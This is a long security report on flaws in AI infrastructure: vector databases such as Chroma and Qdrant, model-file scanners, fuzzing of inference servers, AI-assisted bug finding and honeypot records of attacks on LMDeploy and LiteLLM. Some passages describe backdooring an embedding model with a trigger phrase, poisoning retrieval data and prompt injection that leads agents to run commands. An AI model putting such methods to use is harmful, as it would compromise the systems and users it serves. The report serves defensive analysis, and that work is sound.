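Chroma, another open-source vector database, can compute embeddings itself. When a client creates a collection, it names an embedding model, which the server downloads from Hugging Face. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) describes how a stranger could use this feature to run code on the server. Tonglet is a researcher at HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI.

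The client can send extra settings for loading the model. Chroma checked only that their values were simple types, such as numbers or true/false values, so a client could set trust_remote_code to true and name a model containing malicious Python files. The server downloaded the model and ran the files before checking the client's credentials. It then rejected the request, so the attack looked like a failed call. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10 and, as of its update on 29 May 2026, lists no fix.

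The flaw is in Chroma's Python server, not in its newer Rust server. Since version 1.0.0, the "chroma run" command and the official container images have used the Rust server. Tonglet found that 73% of the Chroma servers discovered through an internet search ran version 1.0.0 or later. This is an upper limit on the share of those servers that are vulnerable, because these versions include both the Python and Rust servers. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported the 73% as the share of deployments with the flaw.

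A complete repair would have to restrict the model settings that clients can send, as well as move the login check ahead of the model loading. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) covers CVE-2026-45833, in which a user with permission to update a collection can run code on the server by supplying the same model settings. Chroma does check the login first in this case, but permission to update a collection should not include permission to run code.

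Three more Chroma flaws concern tenants, the customers or departments that share a server. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026) reports that any logged-in user can read, change or delete any tenant's data. According to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), Chroma's only built-in role system checks whether a user holds a permission but not which tenant it covers, so a user with read access to one tenant can read them all. Replacing that system would not be enough, because HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) explains that Chroma's older interface never passes the tenant's name to the permission check, and that operators cannot turn this interface off.

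The Rust server has the same kind of authorisation failure from version 1.0.0, listed as CVE-2026-8828 in Cyborg's *Tenant Isolation Keeps Breaking in Vector Databases*. Cyborg sells a competing database that encrypts each tenant's data with a separate key, and argues that permission checks in code are not enough. Encryption would limit what an intruder could read, but would not by itself prevent them from deleting records. A company that needs strict separation could also run a separate server for each customer.

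HiddenLayer first reported its findings to Chroma on 17 February 2026 and tried three more times, once through an industry group for sharing security information. It had received no reply when it published the first flaw on 18 May. SecurityWeek reports that an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, says they reported the same flaw in November 2025 and heard nothing. OSV's entry for one of the tenant flaws, updated on 28 October, lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version but doesn't list a fixed one. Version 1.5.9 may have been the newest release when someone entered the range, so operators cannot conclude from this entry that later versions are safe.

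Exposure also depends on how a company uses Chroma. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* explains that the company's AI products include a vulnerable Chroma package but do not run its Python server by default.

### File paths and memory errors in other databases

Vector databases write backups, snapshots and logs to disk, and several have given users too much control over where these files go. *Weaviate security release* (Andreou, 2025) describes two file-handling flaws in the open-source database Weaviate. CVE-2025-67818 let a user who could create objects use special file paths to make Weaviate write files outside the intended directory when it restored a backup. CVE-2025-67819 let a user read files through a feature that moves parts of the database, which is off by default.

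Qdrant, a third open-source vector database, had a flaw that required even fewer permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) reports that a user with read-only access could choose the path of the log file and so add text to other files on the server. A company might well give a read-only key to a component it trusts very little. GitLab's *qdrant has arbitrary file write via `/logger` endpoint* also lists an older path flaw that let an uploaded snapshot be written anywhere on the system.

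pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, had a memory error instead. It can build an HNSW index, a layered graph of neighbouring vectors that makes searches faster. When several processes built such an index together, pgvector could write past the end of a memory buffer. EDB's *CVE-2026-3172* (2026) explains that a user with a database login could exploit this to crash the server or obtain data from other tables. GCVE (2026) includes CISA's assessment that there was no known exploitation, made a day after publication. Customers of a hosted PostgreSQL service have to check which pgvector version the provider runs.

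| Product and identifier | What the attacker needs | Possible damage | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | access to the proxy | full administrative control | before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 in their series |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | access to port 9091 | control of data and users, theft of keys | before 2.5.27; 2.6.0 to before 2.6.10 |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-69111 | access to port 9091 | shutdown | up to 2.6.22; 3.0.0 |
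| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | access to the Python server | running code | 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45833 | permission to update a collection | running code | 0.4.17 to the latest release in June 2026 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45830 | any login | control of other tenants' data | 0.4.17 to 1.5.9 |
| Weaviate, CVE-2025-67818 | permission to create objects | writing files | up to 1.30.19, 1.31.18, 1.32.15 and 1.33.3 in their series |
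| Weaviate, CVE-2025-67819 | access to a feature that is off by default | reading files | 1.30.0 to the same final versions |
| Qdrant, CVE-2026-25628 | read-only access | adding text to files | 1.9.3 to before 1.16.0 |
| pgvector, CVE-2026-3172 | a database login | leaked data, crash | 0.6.0 to 0.8.1 |

Missing or misplaced login checks are the most dangerous weakness in this group because an attacker needs only a network connection. The path and memory flaws generally require an account. In the support assistant, the application holds the database login, so an attacker would have to take over the application or steal its key before exploiting these flaws.

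### Why some databases have few advisories

pgvector leaves logins and permissions to PostgreSQL, so a mistake in those functions would appear in PostgreSQL's advisories. FAISS, Meta's library for vector search, runs inside another program and has no login or network port of its own. These designs leave less room for the flaws that Milvus and Chroma had, although the surrounding program can still have them.

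As with inference libraries, a database may also have few advisories because few people have looked for flaws. HiddenLayer published six flaws in Chroma in less than four weeks in 2026, and anyone comparing databases' advisories in April would have missed them all. HiddenLayer can issue CVE identifiers itself, which helped get these flaws into the register even though Chroma had not replied.

The provider of a hosted database installs the patches, and customers may have no version number to compare with an advisory. Andreou reports that Weaviate had already patched its cloud customers' databases when it published the two path flaws, and had confidentially warned customers with enterprise support in advance. Other companies running Weaviate on their own servers had to upgrade after the announcement.

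A hosted service can also suffer a break-in that no software advisory describes. In late November 2026, intruders entered Qdrant Cloud with stolen credentials that the company used to automate internal operations, then obtained credentials for the systems that run customers' databases, according to *Qdrant взломана. Хакеры захватили административный доступ к облаку* (Antipov, 2026), which is based on the company's notice to customers. Qdrant detected the intrusion on 3 December. By 6 December it had not established that anyone had copied data from those databases, but it could not rule out theft of customers' names and email addresses because it had not logged reads of its user directory.

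Qdrant replaced the stolen credentials and advised customers to change their access keys and check their databases for unexpected changes. On 6 December, Qdrant's *Security maintenance* (2026) announced the urgent replacement of servers in one Azure region, without mentioning the break-in. The company has not explained how the intruders got the first credentials. If they did not exploit a software flaw, the incident may never receive a CVE, and customers have no patched release to install.

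### Loading code and ready-made embeddings

An embedding model can endanger the assistant through the program that loads it, Python files that come with it or its parameters. The Chroma flaws are in the loading program, so they remain even if the company itself uses only a harmless model. vLLM can also serve embedding models, so its repeated failures to block remote model code may matter for them too.

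Some programs accept embeddings that a client has already computed, and the risk depends partly on the format. vLLM accepted them as serialized PyTorch tensors, which led to the memory flaw CVE-2025-62164. The assistant's application avoids that danger by sending Milvus a plain list of numbers. A database can check that the list has the right length, but not that the numbers came from the text stored beside them. An intruder with write access could therefore store a false passage with the embedding of a common question, and Milvus would return the passage whenever customers asked that question.

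### Python code in a second repository

Some popular embedding models work only if the operator allows remote model code. Pinning is then an important protection, but pinning a model's parameters does not always pin its code.

nomic-embed-text-v1.5, an embedding model from the company Nomic, is one example. In its configuration file as it stood in 2024, the auto_map entry for the model class began with nomic-ai/nomic-bert-2048, followed by two hyphens and the name of a Python file and class. The part before the hyphens is the name of another repository on Hugging Face, which holds the code.

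If an engineer reviews both repositories and then sets Transformers' "revision" option to the reviewed version of nomic-embed-text-v1.5, this fixes the parameters and the configuration file. The configuration file names the second repository but not a version of it, so Transformers uses the newest code there unless the engineer also sets "code_revision". An attacker who took over the second repository could change the code that the assistant runs without changing the first repository, so the digest of the parameters would still match.

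Transformers prints a warning when it downloads a new version of such a file, but on an automated server nobody may read it. The engineer can prevent these updates by pinning both repositories, or by keeping reviewed copies of the Python files locally, pointing the configuration at them and blocking further downloads. If Transformers has since added its own support for an architecture, the engineer may be able to refuse remote code altogether.

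### Whether flaws in weights should receive a CVE

A model's weights (its trained parameters) contain no Python code, but an attacker can train them to produce harmful behaviour. For example, an attacker could fine-tune an embedding model so that it places questions about a certain product close to passages containing an unusual phrase, then get that phrase into the assistant's database by opening a support ticket. Tests with ordinary questions would probably not reveal the change.

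Flaws in model weights rarely receive a CVE, partly because they do not fit the usual advisory, which names the affected versions and, where possible, a fixed one. There is no faulty line of code to identify, the behaviour may appear only with certain inputs, and further training may not remove it completely. Others may have published fine-tuned or compressed copies under new names, and someone would have to test each copy for the same behaviour.

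Whether a malicious model qualifies for a CVE ID also depends on the publisher's intent. Under the CVE Program's rules on malicious code, a model published to cause harm would probably not qualify, but a well-known publisher's model that an intruder had altered might.

An attack on a model can receive a CVE identifier. CVE-2019-20634, for example, concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that wrote its scores into message headers. Researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter's classifier and used the copy to find wording that the real filter would let through. This case was easier to register than a hidden behaviour in weights because the exposed scores were a specific defect that Proofpoint could fix.

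One proposal is to issue CVEs for flaws in model weights more widely. Companies already have tools and procedures for handling CVEs, and a shared identifier would let the publishers of fine-tuned copies say whether their versions have the same flaw. The main objection is that people can find countless inputs that make a model misbehave, and giving each one a CVE would add to the work of database staff who already struggle to review every entry. CVSS also has no metric for how often a model shows the behaviour.

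The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a separate register, avoids some of these problems. It covers failures in models and data sets, including ethical and performance problems that would not count as security vulnerabilities. However, an AVID entry alone would not trigger a Dependabot alert.

CVEs seem most useful for model files that someone has deliberately altered. A digest can identify the exact file, and operators can then remove it. Fine-tuned copies have different digests, so their users would also need a reliable record of each copy's base model. Even with a CVE, the support company would need its own inventory of model files to learn that the notice applied to it.

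## Controlled tests of the tools that look for flaws

People find many flaws by reading code, which is slow, so researchers have built tools to do part of the work. Some send a server thousands of generated requests. Others inspect model files, compare package lists with vulnerability databases or have a language model read the code. Experiments can measure how often these tools miss a flaw or raise a false alarm, which advisories never record because they are written only after someone finds a flaw.

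### Fuzzing a server with simultaneous requests

Fuzzing feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for failures. An ordinary fuzzer varies one file or request at a time, so it is unlikely to find faults that appear only when several customers use a server at once. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that looks for such faults in vLLM and SGLang.

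GRIEF's input is a timed list of events, such as sending a request, cancelling it or dropping the connection. It makes new lists by shifting the times, adding or removing events and joining parts of older lists. For example, it can take a list that fills the server's cache and add a burst of requests from another list. It keeps lists that cause unusual behaviour and varies them further. A label on each request fixes its prompt, so GRIEF can send the same prompt under different conditions and compare the answers.

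After each run, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalled requests, very slow first tokens, corrupted answers and cache memory that the server never released. None of these proves a fault, because a busy server is sometimes slow and a model can word an answer in more than one way. GRIEF therefore replays suspicious lists of requests with the model's random choices turned off. If an answer changes, GRIEF finds the first token that differs and compares the model's probabilities for the old and new tokens during the replay. If these were 49% and 51%, rounding differences could explain the change, and GRIEF would dismiss it. If the old token had become very unlikely, GRIEF would report a fault. It can also track which blocks of cache the requests use, and reports suspicious reuse only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the replays.

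The researchers ran GRIEF in eight-hour campaigns with a small Qwen model. They report 15 findings, of which the developers confirmed 10, and two have CVEs. Their breakdown by type covers only 13: seven cases of corrupted shared data (all confirmed), four severe slowdowns (two confirmed) and two crashes (one confirmed).

One of the corruption faults, CVE-2026-7141, lets one user's request spoil another user's answer. To measure the effect, the researchers gave a larger Qwen model school arithmetic problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a harmless request and ten times alongside a request that triggers the fault. In one problem, a baby receives 24, 48 and 15 outfits. The model answered 87 every time the problem ran alone and 63 every time it ran alongside the triggering request. The wrong answer left out the 24, but it was fluent and the server reported no error.

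The fault does not seem to pass text from one user to another. The wrong total uses only numbers from the victim's own problem, and the corrupted answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the text of the request that triggered the fault. This evidence suggests that an attacker can corrupt another user's answer but cannot read that user's prompt or choose what the wrong answer says. A customer using the support assistant could receive faulty instructions for repairing an export, and the company would have no error message to investigate.

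The slowdowns can also affect other clients of the same server. In one test, eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM and typically waited 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. The researchers then added a client that kept sending one permitted type of request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server recovered once the extra client stopped. In SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a mix of requests for a base model and two adapters that crashed the server, although each request was valid on its own.

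These results show that such faults exist, but not what share of them GRIEF finds, because nobody knows how many the two libraries contain. The researchers tested two versions of vLLM and one of SGLang on their own machines. They made the replay check strict to avoid false reports, so it may discard some real faults.

### Scanners for malicious model files

Model files in the unsafe pickle format are still common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). A scanner reads a pickle file without loading it and looks for functions that could do harm.

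Most scanners classify functions by name, using a list of dangerous names, a list of safe ones or both. But the same function can be harmless in one file and malicious in another. Attackers can use Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, and rebuilding many harmless YOLO image-recognition models also requires it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, called DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

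| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner could not process, which makes ModelScan in particular look better than it was. It passed seven malicious files as safe, and its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it scanned only 83 of the 92. Counting the nine it did not scan, it failed to detect 16 files, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out files it could not process. None of the three existing scanners could process seven malicious files built to exploit differences in how scanners and machine-learning frameworks locate the pickle data. An operator who treats a missing result as a clean one would load these files.

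DITTO avoids this problem by letting the framework's own loader find the data. It then simulates the pickle instructions without calling any risky functions, and a language model judges whether the file uses those functions normally. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners. Accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With the default DeepSeek model, DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it classified every file correctly. DITTO's developers also assembled the test files, including two attacks of their own that exploit a weakness they had found in existing scanners, so an independent test might favour DITTO less.

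PickleScan did much worse in an earlier test. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the version built into Hugging Face detected none of the researchers' attack files and labelled them all "not a pickle", including one that did contain a malicious pickle. Most of the attacks used the formats of Keras and skops, two other Python libraries, so the test mainly shows how little a pickle scanner covers outside its own format. JFrog's scanner, which also runs on Hugging Face, caught the malicious pickle. The researchers also found that harmless Keras models triggered a warning if they contained a Lambda layer, which can hold custom Python code.

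The likelihood that a flagged file is malicious depends on how common malicious files are among those an operator downloads, as well as on these rates. Malicious files made up 9% of the sample in the DITTO test, but their share in everyday use is probably far lower. If 10 of 10,000 downloaded pickle files were malicious, then at the measured rates PickleScan would raise nearly 2,900 false alarms along with the 10 correct ones, and DITTO would raise about 70 false ones. Hugging Face's labels show the same problem. It had marked 21 of the pickle files in the popular repositories as unsafe, but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

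Attackers can also run a public scanner on their own file and change the file until it passes. A test on a fixed set of files does not measure this risk. The support company could avoid most of this uncertainty by accepting only safetensors files, but remote model code and maliciously trained weights would still be risks.

### Dependency scanners and copied code

A dependency scanner usually checks a list of a product's packages, called a software bill of materials, against vulnerability databases by name and version, without reading the program's code. Code copied from another project has no entry of its own in that list. For instance, SGLang's developers adapted a vLLM file that contained the ShadowMQ flaw, but an advisory naming only vLLM would not have matched a server running SGLang.

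In *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) tested four scanners on a renamed copy of a vulnerable component from Log4j, a Java logging library. They prepared package lists in two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. No scanner found the flaws when the list gave only the new name. When the list also named the original component, Grype, Trivy and OSV-Scanner found them using the SPDX list but not the CycloneDX one, and CVE-Bin-Tool found them with neither. So even the better scanners found the flaws only when somebody had recorded the copying, which developers who copy a single file are unlikely to do. The test covered only one component, so it cannot give a general miss rate.

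The same researchers tested how scanners handle a statement that a flaw does not affect a product. The statement covered a library that included Log4j but did not use the vulnerable part. Four applications used this library, and three of them also used the vulnerable code directly, so a scanner should have dropped the warning only for the fourth. Trivy dropped all four warnings, hiding three real problems. Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool kept all four.

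Python packages often contain whole libraries written in other languages, as OpenCV does with FFmpeg. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found such libraries in 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI. Because other packages depend on these, the bundled libraries affect 28% of PyPI. Some scanners ignore the bundled libraries and miss their flaws. Others recognise a library's version but not where the copy came from. This causes false alarms, because Linux distributions often repair an old version of a library without moving to a newer one. The four existing methods compared had a precision of at most 32.9%, so at least two-thirds of the flaws they reported did not affect the library.

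The researchers' own tool, PyXSieve, computes a digest of the parts of a library that Python's packaging tools leave unchanged and looks for a match in a collection of libraries from Linux distributions. If there is no match, PyXSieve usually calls a function in the library that returns its version number. In a test, it correctly identified the origin of 216 of 217 libraries and found 99.5% of the CVEs that applied to them, with no false alarms. In the full set of packages, it established the exact origin in 73.4% of cases, or 94.9% where the library had at least one known CVE. The researchers then searched for ten CVEs and found 39 popular packages whose latest version contained a vulnerable library.

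This method does not work for source code that developers have copied and edited. *VulCoCo* (2025) describes a vulnerable function that had been copied into radare2, a tool for analysing programs. The developers had changed names and formatting, and existing tools for detecting copied code missed the function. VulCoCo found it by using a language model to examine uncertain matches. None of these experiments measured how often scanners miss code copied between inference libraries.

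Even a tool that matches software to advisories perfectly cannot report a flaw until the advisory is published. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a study by Imtiaz and colleagues, who found a median of 17 days between the release of a security fix and its advisory.

### Finding and confirming flaws with AI

Language models can search code for flaws that are not yet in any database. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered unusually capable at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months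 ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 organisations, recorded high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget.

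The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one further flaw, of low severity, and made four false reports. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save people time. The model's skill at writing exploits helps because a working exploit is strong evidence that a suspected flaw is real.

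In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme that uses OpenAI's models to examine open-source projects. One of its methods extracts the pattern behind each of a set of old CVEs, searches another project for the same pattern, and filters out likely false alarms and duplicates before an engineer checks the rest. This could find a copied mistake like ShadowMQ that a dependency scanner would miss. The model GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete fuzzing setup for zlib, a compression library, in less than a day. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) estimates that one of the company's specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

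Trail of Bits now considers bugs easy to find but laborious to confirm and fix. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers reviewed every security finding by hand before sending it to a project, because the models also produce many false positives. According to Trail of Bits, models tend to rate every flaw as critical unless they are given guidance. Documents that explain what a project does and does not protect against reduced the false alarms considerably. Neither company's announcement gives the share of findings that the engineers rejected, so the programme's false-alarm rate cannot be compared with those of the model-file scanners. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the programme's success.

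### Repairing flaws

In the first week of Patch the Planet, the engineers proposed 64 public code changes across 19 projects, and the projects had accepted 37 by the time of the announcement. Some of these were new tests or ordinary improvements. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives a later running total of 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. The engineers had written patches for 679 of these issues, and the projects had accepted 472 of those patches, which covers 23% of all the issues found. The developers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, fixed eight privately reported issues within hours.

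The programme also examined LiteLLM, the gateway in the support assistant. In late 2026 LiteLLM announced that the work was complete and that fixes and advisories would follow over three to four weeks. Fixes for the most severe flaws would go to a private registry first. The announcement does not give the number of flaws, and it also covers flaws that independent researchers had reported, so counting the advisories will not show how many Trail of Bits found with AI. Until the fixes arrive, the support company will not know which flaws its gateway has, only that it has some.

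Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tested repair on its own. Their benchmark, LiLCVE, contains 116 known flaws in AI software. In 41, a language model's output or decision is part of the attack, as in a flaw in the vLLM code that interprets a model's requests to use tools. The other 75 are conventional, such as one that let users make LiteLLM send requests to addresses they chose. The researchers combined five repair programs with four language models and gave each combination a description of the flaw. A repair counted only if the software still built, blocked several versions of the attack and passed tests of its normal functions.

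On average, the 20 combinations repaired 36.6% of the conventional flaws and 25.8% of those involving a language model. The best results were 60% and 54%, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the size of the repairs, since the developers' own repairs changed a median of 14 lines for the conventional flaws and 43 for those involving a language model.

The most common kind of failed repair kept the software working but left some version of the attack possible. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, one repair removed dangerous web code from messages on the usual path but missed messages that reached the screen another way. vLLM's developers had made a similar mistake with their error messages. Other repairs stopped the attack but broke legitimate uses. LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to data, had a flaw that let a model's database query create files. The AI repair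 rejected queries containing certain words, including harmless queries where "attach" was part of a name. The developers had instead set the database to block the dangerous action.

These rates will soon be out of date. Depending on the repair program, GPT-4o fixed 7% to 14% of the flaws involving a language model, while the newer GPT-5.2-Codex fixed 23% to 54%. Repairs are also easier in the benchmark than in practice, because the researchers had already confirmed each flaw and written the tests for judging the repair, which a maintainer with a new report has to do first.

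## Advisory counts, internet scans and honeypots

In these experiments, researchers chose the software and the flaws themselves. Other studies examine what happens outside the laboratory by counting published advisories, scanning the internet for servers that accept requests from anyone, or running honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers do. For the support assistant, the most worrying results concern LiteLLM, because attackers have exploited several of its flaws.

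### What 295 advisories contain

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for words such as "openai", "vllm", "embeddings" and "milvus". They found 295 advisories covering 133 packages and sorted the packages by hand. Running or coordinating language models was the main purpose of 84 packages, which accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, including Milvus and Weaviate, often support such systems and accounted for 34 advisories.

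The other 35 advisories, about one in eight, concerned packages that had little to do with language models. Relevant flaws that a keyword search misses are harder to count. For example, it would miss the flaw in FFmpeg's image decoder that helped make the vLLM takeover possible, because an advisory about a video tool is unlikely to mention language models.

GitHub's advisories label flaws with entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of programming mistakes. The most frequent label was code injection, with 24 uses, followed by command injection and deserialization of untrusted data, with 22 each. In an injection flaw, a program mixes outside data into code or a command and runs the result. Path traversal, which let Weaviate users write files outside the intended directory, had 18 uses. Programmers have made all these mistakes for decades, and Shifat and colleagues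 found no evidence of new weakness classes specific to language-model software.

They are probably right about the code, but their method could hardly have led to a different conclusion. People who file advisories choose labels from an existing list, so a new kind of mistake would get the nearest old label. The label also depends on who chooses it. GitHub and Red Hat, for example, classified the same vLLM leak differently. No single kind of mistake dominates, since the advisories carried 99 different labels and the most common one applied to about 8% of them.

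To look for risks that CWE labels leave out, the researchers randomly sampled 100 of the 260 relevant advisories. Two of the researchers independently assigned each advisory to one or more of ten risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled their differences by discussion.

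The most common risk was "supply chain", with 44 advisories, followed by "excessive agency", in which a model has too much power to act, with 20, and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text manipulates the model, with 18. The annotators found more than one risk in 37 advisories. In one of these, an attacker's prompt changed the input a model passed to a tool, the program did not check that input, and the tool ran it as a command. Its CWE label, command injection, does not indicate that a model was involved.

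The annotators also used the supply-chain category for ordinary mistakes in components, such as missing login checks, so the figure of 44 is not a count of packages that someone had tampered with.

The overlaps between categories imply that 29 of the 100 advisories involved prompt injection, excessive agency or unsafe handling of a model's output. The corresponding share in Ma and colleagues' benchmark for repair programs was 35%. Both collections suggest that most published flaws in AI software are conventional, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because Ma and colleagues defined the group differently and were not trying to estimate its share of all advisories.

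Software that people examine closely tends to have more advisories, as vLLM's long list suggested. After an attack on its releases in March 2026, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started paying outsiders for reports of flaws. One of those reports led to the advisory for CVE-2026-42208, a critical flaw that attackers soon tried to use. LiteLLM's total therefore rose partly because more people were looking. Advisory counts also depend on a package's age. Shifat and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 1,396 reports on Python packages, in which flaws often took more than three years to surface. Many AI packages are not much older than that, so their present advisories may cover only a small part of their flaws.

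### Servers that answer strangers

An internet scanner contacts many addresses on the ports where a program usually listens and compares the replies with known ones. A page title, an error message or the format of a model list can identify the program. Some programs also give their version number, but a scanner usually cannot detect which optional features are on or what data a server holds.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan by Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private internet connections. The scan found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required HTTP authentication. An endpoint is an address where a program responds to requests. One server can have several, so the number of companies behind them is probably smaller.

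An HTTP authentication gate normally requires credentials before a web server will serve a page. Many applications instead show everyone their front page and ask for a key only when a request would use the model or the data. A scanner that checks only the front page for a gate would count such an application among the 98%, even though strangers can do very little with it. The count shows that many AI services are reachable from the internet, but not what share of them anyone can use.

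Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that in February 2026 the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways and tested whether they accepted the default master key, which appears throughout LiteLLM's quick-start guides. Of these gateways, 294 (9.6%) accepted the key, including 191 that required no authentication.

A strong key does not protect a LiteLLM gateway from CVE-2026-42208, which lets an attacker reach the database before the gateway has determined whether a key is valid. A fully patched gateway can still be open to anyone who has read the guide if it uses the default key. To count vulnerable servers, researchers therefore need at least the version, and often the settings as well. Tonglet's survey of Chroma had only the versions, so it could give only an upper limit.

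Scans also miss everything behind a firewall, including the support company's vLLM server. Wiz can see some of these systems through its customers, and its data put LiteLLM in roughly a third of cloud environments, but companies that buy cloud security products may not be typical. Scans can also overcount, since some servers that look vulnerable are other researchers' honeypots.

### Attacks on decoy servers

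On 21 April 2026, GitHub added CVE-2026-33626, the flaw that lets a requester make LMDeploy connect to internal addresses, to its main advisory database. Sysdig, which sells attack-detection software, then put a decoy running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy on the internet. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub's notice.

The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. The first gave the address of Amazon's metadata service in place of an image, to try to get the machine's cloud credentials. In the second, the attacker tried the usual port of Redis, a data store that often runs beside an inference server. The attacker then gave the address of an outside service that records who contacts it, which would confirm that LMDeploy was fetching the addresses it received. After reading the server's list of routes,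 the attacker tried one that disconnects cooperating LMDeploy servers from each other, then tested three more ports on the machine.

Sysdig found no public exploit code for the flaw at the time. The advisory named the affected file and parameter and described the missing check, which would have been enough for a skilled programmer to write an exploit. Sysdig suggests that a language model could also turn such a notice into an attack. This is plausible, but ten requests are too little evidence to determine how the attacker wrote them. The attacker also switched between two models during the session. Sysdig takes this as a sign that the attacker expected one model to refuse suspicious input, but a script that tried both names would have left the same trace.

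Sysdig counts the 12.5 hours from when the advisory reached GitHub's main database, three days after LMDeploy's developers had published it on their own project page. It uses the later date because project pages are hard to search and most alert services draw on the main database. An attacker who watches the project page has the extra three days. Sysdig's observation of the first attack on the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42208 has a similar gap.

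| Event (April 2026, UTC) | LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on the project's page | 18 April, 15:09 | 20 April, 21:14 |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database | 21 April, 15:04 | 24 April, 16:17 |
| First attack that Sysdig saw | 22 April, 03:35 | 26 April, 04:24 |
| Delay from the main database | 12 h 31 min | 36 h 7 min |
| Delay from the project's page | 84 h 26 min | 127 h 10 min |

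An attack on a decoy shows that somebody had a method of attack by that time. This gives only an upper limit on how long attackers needed, since someone may have attacked a real server earlier. Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy did not exist yet on 19 or 20 April, so it could not have recorded an attack on those days. A single attack also does not show how many attackers there were, whether they harmed anybody or how quickly attackers usually move. Security companies have little reason to write about a decoy that nobody attacked, so the published cases probably lean towards fast attacks.

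A decoy also accepts attempts that a real server might block. Amazon's newer metadata service gives credentials only to a program that has first requested a token, and an attacker cannot make that kind of request through the LMDeploy flaw. The attacker's first step would have failed on a server that enforced the newer version.

Watching decoys for longer gives a better idea of what attackers want. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to its decoys between 15 April and 24 May 2026. The requests targeted CVE-2026-40217, a flaw in a LiteLLM feature for testing custom safety filters, and each contained a guessed master key. If the guesses included the default key, it would have worked on about one in ten of the gateways Wiz scanned in February. There may have been far fewer than 569 attackers, since one script can send hundreds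 of requests.

Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Chroma, Ollama and other AI programs for 90 days. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who knew these programs well. On LiteLLM decoys, they read the master key from the running program's memory, which an ordinary search for credential files would miss. They also asked the model behind LiteLLM for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the key or use the model at the owner's expense. On a decoy of Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named like the one Anthropic's coding tool creates.

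Honeypots do not record everything. In attacks on several programs for building AI agents, Wiz saw the commands the agents ran but did not capture the prompts that caused them. Its article includes a reconstructed prompt and labels it as reconstructed.

### Two LiteLLM flaws that attackers used

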